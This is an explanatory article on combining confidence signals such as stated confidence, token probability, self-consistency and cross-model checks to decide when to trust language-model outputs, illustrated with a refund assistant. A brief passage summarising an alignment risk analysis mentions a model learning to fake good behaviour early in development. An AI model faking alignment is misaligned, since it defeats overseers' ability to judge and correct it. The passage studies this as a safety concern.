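# Combining independent confidence signals in language model systems

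## Confidence signals, calibration and decision points

Combining independent confidence signals is a method for deciding when to trust a language model's output, such as an answer, a plan or a command. The software around the model makes two or more separate estimates of how likely the output is to be right. If the estimates are high enough, the system goes ahead. Otherwise, it holds the output back or hands the case to a person. Engineers combine estimates because every known one misses some errors, and a second may miss different ones.

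An online shop might use an assistant to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The assistant reads the message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and decides whether to approve or refuse the request. It can then carry out its decision or pass the case to an employee. Passing on every case would be safe but pointless, because the employee would do all the work. If the assistant carries out every decision, each wrong one costs the shop or the customer money.

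OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the guide advises builders to send high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The false answer looked just like a true one, so a system meant to stop such answers needs evidence other than their wording.

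A *confidence signal* is a number or flag that the system attaches to an output and that should track how likely the output is to be correct. A *decision point* is where the system commits to giving an answer, calling a tool (outside software, such as the shop's payment system), moving to the next step or handing over to a person. A rule then turns the signal into a choice. The simplest rule is a threshold. For example, the system pays a refund if confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise asks an employee. Withholding an answer or action in this way is called *abstention*. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions other responses to low confidence, including an external check and a stronger model.

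The confidence signal and the decision rule are separate, and a good signal does not guarantee a good decision. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and recorded both the confidence that models gave and whether they abstained. The confidence stayed about as informative as before, but the models failed to abstain when abstaining was the better choice. The right decision also depends on the stakes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two actions with the same risk of failure can call for different treatment. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it again, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Similarly, a refusal that an employee can overturn the next day is easier to undo than a payment already made.

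### Calibration and discrimination

A signal is *calibrated* if, of the outputs given confidence $p$, a share $p$ are correct. With $c$ for the confidence and $Y = 1$ for a correct output, the condition is

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the signal takes.}$$

A perfectly calibrated signal can still be useless for deciding which verdicts to let through. Suppose that 90 of 100 refund verdicts are right and the signal is 0.9 every time. The signal is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold either lets through all 100 verdicts or stops them all. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use such a constant predictor to argue against calibration as the main test of a confidence estimate. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, came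 close to this in practice, giving nearly the same confidence on every case.

The constant signal lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing and the constant signal both score 0.5.

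Suppose a different signal gives 0.99 to each of the 90 right verdicts and 0.95 to each of the 10 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated, because none of the verdicts scored 0.95 is right. The rule "pay if confidence is at least 0.9" would act on all ten errors. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that the threshold is in the wrong place when the score is uncalibrated. Checking past cases and raising the threshold to 0.97 would block all ten errors without blocking any right verdicts. AUROC does not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, as *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) shows.

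A model with worse calibration can have a better confidence signal for choosing which cases to send to a person. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had language models decide whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of content as harmful. Gemma-2-9B had a higher calibration error than OLMo-2-7B, 0.168 against 0.127. Hu then kept only the half of each model's decisions with the highest confidence, as if a person reviewed the rest. Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

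Calibration also depends on the set of cases over which a signal is measured. Suppose 80% of the shop's requests are simple and 20% are disputed, and the assistant is right on 97% of the simple ones and 62% of the disputed ones. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so a signal that always reports 0.9 passes the calibration test. On the disputed requests, where the shop most needs a warning, that signal is 28 points too high. Matta and colleagues make the general point that good calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on its parts.

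Two formulas are standard for measuring how far a signal's numbers are off. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts the outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, $N$ is the number in all, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share correct in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ its average confidence. The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

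$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Five refund verdicts are enough to work them out.

| Verdict | Confidence | Outcome | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | wrong (0) | 0.36 |

To compute the ECE, we put the verdicts at 0.9 in one bin and those at 0.6 in another. The first bin holds three of the five verdicts, all correct, so its gap is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The second holds two, one of them correct, so its gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The ECE is 3/5 × 0.1 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The Brier score is the sum of the last column divided by five, or 0.55/5 = 0.11.

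A constant signal of 0.8 on the same five verdicts, four of which are right, has an ECE of 0, better than the 0.10 of the signal in the table. But its Brier score is 0.16, worse than the table signal's 0.11. The measures disagree because the Brier score also takes discrimination into account. Lin and colleagues cite a decomposition of the Brier score into a calibration term, minus a term for how well the signal separates easy cases from hard ones, plus a term for the base rate, which no signal can change. For the signal in the table, these come to 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.11. For the constant signal, the first two terms are 0, so its score is 0.16.

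Another weakness of the ECE is that it depends on the bins. If all five verdicts in the table are put in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the share correct is 0.8, so the ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.02. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning rule and sample size.

### Two meanings of "calibration method"

People use "calibration method" to mean either a way to obtain a confidence signal, such as asking the model how sure it is, or a way to correct the scores of an existing signal. The distinction matters when combining several methods. Here, *recalibration* means correcting a signal by fitting a function that turns its raw scores into probabilities, using labelled cases (past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong).

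*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) sets out two common functions of this sort. Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, $T$:

$$g(p) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Temperature scaling with $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With $T = 3$, a raw 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a raw 0.95 becomes 0.73. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises. It can fit almost any rising shape, but its steps are unreliable when there are few labelled cases.

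Both functions take only the raw score as input, not the refund request, so two verdicts with the same raw score get the same corrected score, even if one is right and the other wrong. Two rescalings of the same raw score are therefore one signal, however different their formulas look. In Hu's experiment, all six general-purpose models were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The decisions and the order of the confidences did not change, so a reviewer working up from the least confident item would have seen the same items in the same order. *The Score Granularity Gap* compared temperature scaling with another rescaling, beta calibration. Each had the lower ECE in four of eight comparisons, by negligible margins, and the ranking was identical.

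Isotonic regression has flat steps that give the same value to scores that used to differ, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that such ties can shift the AUROC. The shift comes from merging scores, not from new evidence about the case.

When a vendor advertises three calibration methods, a useful test is whether each could distinguish two outputs that the others score the same. A method that obtains its own signal might, but one that only rescales an existing score cannot.

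Confidence signals fall into a few families. *Stated confidence* is the probability a model gives in words or digits when asked how sure it is. *Token probability* is the probability the model computed for the pieces of text it wrote. *Self-consistency* is the share of repeated samples from one model that agree on the answer. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Cross-model disagreement* is how far other models' answers differ in meaning from the answer being tested. An *external check* compares the output with something outside the models, such as an order record.

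The choice of signal makes a large difference. On 1,500 factual questions, Matta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.825 from agreement among 16 samples, while two methods that had the model rate or verify a single answer reached 0.559 and 0.596, not far above guessing. In Hu's moderation task, however, token probability ranked errors better than agreement among samples did. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output, on four models and four dataset settings, and no method was best in every case.

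### Defence in depth

The idea of layering imperfect protections, known as defence in depth, is much older than language models. The term comes from the military, where it means several lines of defence in place of a single strong one. Wellock (2016), a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces it to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line met another behind it. The builders of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the idea, using sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a third shutdown system that would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators. The term seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a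 letter to Congress.

Defence in depth requires levels that are independent, as well as more than one level. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a ship, where total engine failure is less likely with four fairly reliable engines than with one excellent engine, and less likely still if the four are of different types. For example, bad diesel fuel would stop four diesel engines at once but would not stop a nuclear steam engine. The International Atomic Energy Agency made independence a requirement in its 2006 safety principles, which call the independent effectiveness of the levels "a necessary element of defence in depth".

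Chemical engineers define independence more strictly. In the 1990s, companies in the process industries developed layer of protection analysis, a simplified way to estimate the risk of an accident from the protections in its path. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an independent protection layer as one that can stop the accident regardless of what set it off and what any other layer does. The first condition is easy to overlook. If the refund assistant errs because the policy document in its database is out of date, a second model that reads the same document is not an independent layer against that error, even if a different company built it.

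Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the principle to AI safety methods and warn that layers with exactly the same failure modes add no protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the case for layers as arithmetic, and that arithmetic depends on the layers failing independently. Confidence signals are less likely to fail independently than a ship's engines are, because they often come from the same model reading the same request.

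### The running example

All the calculations from here on use the same invented numbers. The refund assistant makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Once its threshold is set, a confidence signal either flags a decision as doubtful or lets it pass. A *miss* is a wrong decision that the signal lets pass, and a *false flag* is a correct decision that it flags. Every signal in the example misses 20% of the wrong decisions and flags 5% of the correct ones.

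| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 800 | 200 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Right decisions | 450 (false flags) | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

With no signal, the assistant carries out 10,000 decisions, and 10% of them are wrong. With one signal, it carries out 8,750, of which 200, or about 2.3%, are wrong. An employee reviews the other 1,250 and finds that 64% are errors. A second signal can catch at most the remaining 200 errors, and each time it flags one of the 8,550 correct decisions that now pass, it gives the employee another case to review.

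## When a second signal catches errors the first one misses

Suppose the shop adds a second signal to its refund assistant and carries out a decision only if both signals pass it. The first signal let 200 wrong decisions through. The second also misses 20% of wrong decisions overall, so it would let 40 of those 200 through if they were no harder to catch than other wrong decisions. They are often harder, so more than 40 get through. For example, a refusal based on an outdated policy may pass both signals.

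### The joint miss rate

To calculate how many errors get past both signals, take only the wrong decisions. Let $M_1$ be 1 when the first signal misses a wrong decision and 0 when it catches it, and define $M_2$ in the same way for the second signal. The miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages of $M_1$ and $M_2$. A wrong decision gets through only when both are 1, which is when their product is 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of the product. By the definition of covariance,

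$$\mathbb{E}[M_1 M_2] = m_1 m_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(M_1, M_2).$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability $m$ and otherwise 0 has standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the misses, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

In the running example both miss rates are 0.2 and both standard deviations are 0.4, so the joint miss rate is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$.

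| Correlation of misses, $\rho$ | Joint miss rate | Errors let through | Errors the second signal removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 168 | 32 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of additional errors the second signal catches, compared with independent signals. The second signal misses 120 of the 200 errors that the first one missed (60%), but only 80 of the 800 that the first one caught (10%). When the two signals have the same overall miss rate, $\rho$ equals the difference between those two percentages.

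The correlation can also be negative, if each signal tends to catch the errors the other misses. In the example it can go as low as −0.25, where the two signals never miss the same error. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, so under this rule adding a second signal never increases the number of missed errors.

Here $\rho$ is the correlation over wrong decisions only. A correlation over all decisions can mislead, because two signals that both track correctness will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the two signals in the example are independent among the wrong decisions and also among the right ones. Their flags still have a correlation of 0.46 over all 10,000 decisions. If each signal missed only 10% of errors, that correlation would rise to 0.56, but $\rho$ would still be 0.

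The formula also doesn't count the correct decisions that a signal flags by mistake. A coin toss that flags half of all decisions is independent of every other signal, and adding it would cut the 200 remaining errors to 100. By this measure it beats a real signal with a 20% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5, but it would also send half of the correct decisions to an employee. Low correlation is useful only if the signal also flags errors more often than correct decisions.

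### What shared failures do to layered protection

Dung and Mai use a similar calculation to argue for layering safety techniques, but also against trusting the layers too readily. In their example, a single technique fails with probability 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If they fail in exactly the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique.

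For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, the formula gives $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, so the risk rises linearly between the same two extremes. A small correlation increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the signals are better. In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the errors let through from 40 to 56. For two signals that each miss only 1% of errors, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

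Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different cases over one that fails less often but tends to fail when the others do. The formula supports this for some numbers. Suppose the shop can add one of two signals to its first. The more accurate candidate misses only 10% of errors, but its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with those of the existing signal, so the pair would let 92 errors through. The less accurate candidate misses 30%, but independently of the existing signal, so that pair would let only 60 through. A correlation of only about 0.17 between the less accurate candidate's misses and those of the existing signal would eliminate this advantage.

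They applied the idea to alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, and judged seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activations, has two weaknesses in their table: a model that learns early in its development to fake good behaviour, and training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, has five weaknesses, including both of those, so adding it would cover neither. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, also has five clear weaknesses, but early deception is not among them, so adding it would leave only the dangerous carry-over to new situations uncovered.

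These are judgements from reading and reasoning, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. A tick in their table shows that a technique is exposed to a condition, but not how often it fails there, so we can't get a value for $\rho$ from the table. We can still compare confidence signals the same way, by asking which of the remaining errors an additional layer would catch.

### One strong check against several weak ones

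A builder with a limited budget might do better with one strong check than with several weak ones. A single check is better than a pair if its miss rate is below the pair's joint miss rate, which in the running example is 4% when the two signals are independent, 12% when their correlation is 0.5, and 16.8% when it is 0.8. So a comparison with the order record that misses 10% of errors would catch fewer errors than an independent pair but more than a moderately correlated pair.

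Adding a third and fourth weak signal may not help much. The formula covers only pairs, so estimating the effect of more signals requires an assumption about why they miss the same errors. Suppose that some errors have a common cause, such as the outdated policy, that makes every signal miss them, and that the signals miss the remaining errors independently. A miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 then imply that 111 of the 1,000 errors have the common cause, and that each signal misses 10% of the other 889. One signal lets 200 errors through, two let through 120, three let through 112, and ten still let through 111. If the signals were fully independent, three would let through only 8. When the common cause is an outdated policy, adding one check that reads the current policy helps more than adding any number of signals that don't.

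Deliberate attacks strengthen the case for a single strong check. Miss rates are averages over the errors that happen to occur, but a customer trying to cheat the shop does not send typical requests. Once he finds a wording that gets past both signals, he can reuse and share it. The average joint miss rate therefore matters less against him than whether such a wording exists and how hard it is to find.

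The objection is sound advice about priorities, but it doesn't show that a strong check should be used alone. If a check misses 1% of errors and the shop adds a signal that misses 20%, at most 1% get through, and fewer if the second signal catches any that the first misses. The shop also has to establish how strong the check is. To be 95% sure that it misses less than 1% of errors, the shop would have to run it on about 300 wrong decisions without a miss. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique is dependable enough where a failure would be catastrophic. For many outputs, such as a judgement on whether a customer's account is believable, the shop has no record to compare with and can get only weak signals.

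### Two signals from the same model

The easiest second signal to get comes from the model that produced the answer. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, can give a confidence estimate on each run, and a second run shows whether it reaches the same answer. Each run takes a lot of compute, so a builder has to choose between using several runs for one signal and combining two signals over fewer runs.

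Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the two options in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three openly available models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and technical subjects, and six in what they call humanities, which includes law and business. They drew ten samples per question, then repeatedly picked two, five or eight of them to test each signal at that sample size. They averaged stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer. The combined signal was the unweighted average of that figure and self-consistency. AUROC is multiplied by 100 here, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

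| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and technical | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence, 2 samples | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Average of both, 2 samples | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Average of both, 8 samples | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

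In all three groups, averaging stated confidence and self-consistency with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. Most of the improvement came from combining the signals. In mathematics, a second sample by itself improved stated confidence by 2.1 points, and averaging in self-consistency added another 10.8.

This is surprising at first, because self-consistency with two samples is so crude. It is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. For a signal with only two values, the AUROC is (1 + d)/2, where d is the rate at which right answers get the higher value minus the rate at which wrong answers do. The AUROC of 70.6% in mathematics therefore means that the two samples matched about 41 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Stated confidence evidently did not already include this information.

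The mathematics result depends heavily on 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, which make up a third of the mathematics average. gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right, which left only two or three errors to rank. Without the AIME, the combined signal with two samples scores 81.6 in mathematics and stated confidence with eight samples scores 81.2, nearly a tie. The gain from adding self-consistency at two samples falls from 10.8 points to 5.1, close to the 4.4 and 4.5 in the other two groups.

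With two samples each, the average of the two signals beat both single signals on all 17 tasks. On 14 tasks, the two-sample average also beat both single signals when they used eight samples. The exceptions were AIME, law and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In law, stated confidence was barely better than guessing, and self-consistency alone scored 66.8 with eight samples, against 65.4 for the two-sample average.

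Del and colleagues varied the weight on self-consistency from 0 to 1 and found nearly the same AUROC at every mixture, with a drop only when one signal was left out entirely. Part of the reason is probably arithmetic. Suppose all stated confidences lie between 0.8 and 1. With two samples, any weight on self-consistency above about 0.29 but below 1 ranks every question with matching answers above every question without, and stated confidence sets the order within each group. All those weights therefore give the same ranking and the same AUROC. This helps builders with few labelled cases, since they have little to tune.

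The benefit of averaging the two signals shrinks as samples are added. Between two samples and eight, the average's lead over the better single signal fell from 10.8 points to 7.0 in mathematics, from 4.4 to 3.7 in science and technical subjects, and only from 4.5 to 4.4 in humanities. Del and colleagues connect the decline to a rising rank correlation between the two signals, which order the questions more similarly as samples are added. However, they computed that correlation over all questions, and both signals were also getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That improvement raises the correlation even when the signals' misses are unrelated, so the correlation does not measure $\rho$.

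Adding self-consistency to stated confidence barely helped for Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model's wrong answers were nearly as consistent as its right ones, and self-consistency with eight samples scored only 59.7. Stated confidence scored 77.7, and averaging the two signals gave 78.0.

The three models are mid-sized, chosen so that sampling them many times was practical, and larger ones may behave differently. The experiment tested only ranking, not calibration. Besides improving the signals, going from two to eight samples raised the accuracy of the majority answer in mathematics from 89.6% to 91.9%. The main limit is that both signals come from the same model. If it has learned something false, it can repeat the mistake in every sample and state high confidence each time.

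### Hybrids in a wider comparison

Del and colleagues tested one combination of two signals. Wang and Zhang's benchmark covers 24 methods, some that rely on one kind of signal and several that merge different kinds, which they call hybrids. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, and five samples when a method needed repeated answers. TriviaQA (factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation) ask for free-form answers, while TruthfulQA was multiple choice. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. The table gives average AUROC for some of the methods, with a dash where the comparison did not include the method.

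| Method | Evidence it uses | Free answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf (hybrid) | Stated confidence and answers under cautious and confident prompts | 82.64 | 76.50 |
| VPD, five samples | Stated confidence spread over several candidate answers | 82.53 | 84.43 |
| DiNCo (hybrid) | Agreement, and stated confidence compared with that in rival answers | 81.65 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement among samples | 78.28 | – |
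| BSDetector (hybrid) | Agreement, and the model's verdict on its own answer | 77.61 | – |
| Plain stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence in one answer | 72.15 | 75.78 |
| T3 | Stated confidence after an explanation for each option | – | 85.81 |
| UF Calibration (hybrid) | Uncertainty about the question, and how firmly the model keeps to an option | – | 85.60 |

Wang and Zhang conclude that hybrids perform well under most conditions, and the table supports this with some qualifications. A hybrid came first on free answers, but its lead over VPD was 0.11 points, too small to rank the two. VPD also had the best average calibration on free answers, with an ECE of 0.086. On multiple choice, SteerConf fell to tenth of the 16 variants tested, behind two methods that asked for stated confidence in a single pass. The best method for ranking answers also varied by model, with SteerConf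 first for the two Qwen models and VPD first for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-5-mini, the best was another method that asks for several candidate answers.

BSDetector is the method most similar to the average that Del and colleagues tested, since it also combines the model's opinion of its answer with agreement among samples. Yet it scored slightly below SelfCheckGPT, which uses agreement alone. The two measure agreement differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a signal. Still, BSDetector only asks the model whether its answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, which may carry less information than a stated percentage and so add less to the combination.

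Adding more agents did not reliably help either. A method in which a group of agents proposes answers and then deliberates averaged 78.68 on free answers. Another, which builds a tree of arguments for and against an answer, reached 72.10, no better than asking once for a confidence estimate. Wang and Zhang suggest that during deliberation the majority can persuade a correct minority to agree with it. Agents that influence one another will tend to make the same errors, which raises $\rho$ in the formula.

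Small tests can't settle which signal or combination is best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals and a combination on 50 GPQA questions answered by OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, stated confidence was best for choosing which answers to withhold, and averaging the signals' ranks gave the best calibration. All the differences were within wide margins of error, so another trial of that size could easily favor a different method.

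### Evidence from outside the model's own opinion

Results look steadier where the signals measure different things. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combined three signals for computer code: the model's uncertainty over the tokens it wrote, a signal at the level of the algorithm, and the results of generated tests. Across five models and four benchmarks, the combination was best or tied for best in every case tested. Token uncertainty did well on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, while generated tests did well on the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. A builder who didn't know in advance which kind of task would come up would therefore have gained from having all three signals. Code is a favourable case, however, because a program can be tested by running it, which isn't possible for something like a refund decision.

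For text, another model can supply some of the missing evidence. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the errors that matter for the joint miss rate, those that the first signal passes. It pooled several datasets and selected the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples varied least. Even among these, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference was smaller among answers on which the model's own samples already varied a good deal, but self-consistency can flag those without help. The comparison is between typical levels of disagreement, so it doesn't show how many confident errors a given threshold would catch. Adding cross-model disagreement brought large improvements on HotpotQA, where models tend to be overconfident.

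## Choosing signals that look at different evidence

Other models' answers can expose a confident error that repeated answers from one model can miss. Before adding a second signal, a builder needs to know what it depends on and which errors it would not detect. For example, if an assistant reads an outdated policy, repeated runs and the assistant's stated confidence add no information about the current policy.

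### Token probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it could write. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole output. Longer outputs nearly always have lower products, so Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used the geometric mean:

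$$c_{\text{token}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, given the request and the text before it. For 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.95. But the mean can hide a single low-probability token. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that sets the refund amount has 0.3, the mean is still 0.93. A builder can avoid this by using only the probability of the token that states the decision, such as "approve" or "refuse".

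This signal takes almost no extra work to get, because many services return the probabilities along with the text. It can also rank answers well. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, on four sets of questions. The probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of about 0.84 on three sets and 0.67 on the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions.

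The decision token's probability is much less informative when the model reasons at length first. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on commonsense questions and content moderation, sampling 64 answers per question. Depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the answers. On test questions from the same two datasets, the models were right only 67% to 82% of the time.

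To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions on which a model was nearly certain and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the decision token extracts the conclusion of the reasoning and carries no information about whether that conclusion is right. If the refund assistant misreads a delivery date and then reasons flawlessly from the wrong date, it can still give the word "refuse" a probability of 0.99.

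The experiment covers only one family of fairly small models, and some of a model's uncertainty may still show in tokens earlier in the reasoning. But averaging over all the tokens doesn't recover it reliably. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, averaged this way for eight models on four mathematics benchmarks and got an average ECE of about 0.4, probably in part because most tokens in a long calculation are easy to predict. Training a model to decide without writing out its reasoning works better. On the commonsense questions, it cut the ECE of the three Qwen3 models from 0.17–0.30 to 0.06–0.09, though the models that Yaldiz and colleagues trained to reason first were about three percentage points more accurate on average.

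### Stated confidence

Any model that returns text can state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The model bases this number on the same information as its answer, so an error in that information can produce both a wrong answer and high confidence in it. Some models also give high numbers by default. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Llama 3.2 3B stated an average confidence of 98.8% but was right 65.1% of the time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.548, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

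Tao and colleagues found that versions of Qwen3 trained to be helpful were better calibrated than versions without that training, and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is evidence, at least for Qwen3, against what Hobelsberger and colleagues suspect, which is that such training also teaches models to sound confident.

Tao and colleagues also had a second model read each answer and score its hedging, meaning words such as "probably" and "might". Across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, this worked better than either token probability or a stated number. Small models often ignored the instructions, and part of the method's success with them came from this rather than from hedging. The second model scored those replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong.

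Stated confidence combined across several samples can overlap heavily with self-consistency. Hobelsberger and colleagues took five samples on GSM8K, added up the stated confidences of those that agreed with the majority, and divided by the sum of all five. This raised the AUROC considerably, to 0.736. But if every sample states 99%, the confidences cancel and the formula gives the share of samples that agree, which is self-consistency. The average stated confidence on that task was 98.8%, so most of the gain probably came from agreement between samples. Pairing this version of stated confidence with self-consistency would therefore add little.

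### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Self-consistency also needs only text, but it takes several runs. If the assistant considers the request about the broken kettle five times, the system has to decide which of the five answers count as the same. This is easy for "approve" and "refuse" and harder for free text. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. A smaller model that judges whether one sentence implies another can do the grouping.

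| Sample | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund the full price. | Refund |
| 2 | Pay the customer back in full. | Refund |
| 3 | Give all the money back. | Refund |
| 4 | Refuse, because the return period is over. | Refusal |
| 5 | Send a new kettle instead. | Replacement |

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the standard formula for entropy, with $P_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$:

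$$H = -\sum_{k} P_k \ln P_k$$

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. If all five answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0. Comparing exact wordings would put each answer in its own group and give 1.61, the same as for five conflicting verdicts. Self-consistency is 0.6, the share of the largest group. If sample 5 were also a refusal, self-consistency would stay at 0.6, but the entropy would fall to 0.67 because only two verdicts would remain.

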